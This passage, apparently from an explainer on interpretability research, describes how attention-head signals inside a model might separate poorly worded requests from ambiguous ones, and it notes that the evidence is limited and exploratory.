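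This suggests a way to distinguish poor wording from missing information by looking inside a model. Weak signals for the right task would indicate poor wording, and strong signals for a second task would indicate ambiguity, even if the model always gave the same answer. The evidence so far covers mostly simple tasks with one-word descriptions, and the researchers call their work on ambiguity exploratory. The heads they found also accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so how a model interprets a request may depend heavily on other parts of the model.
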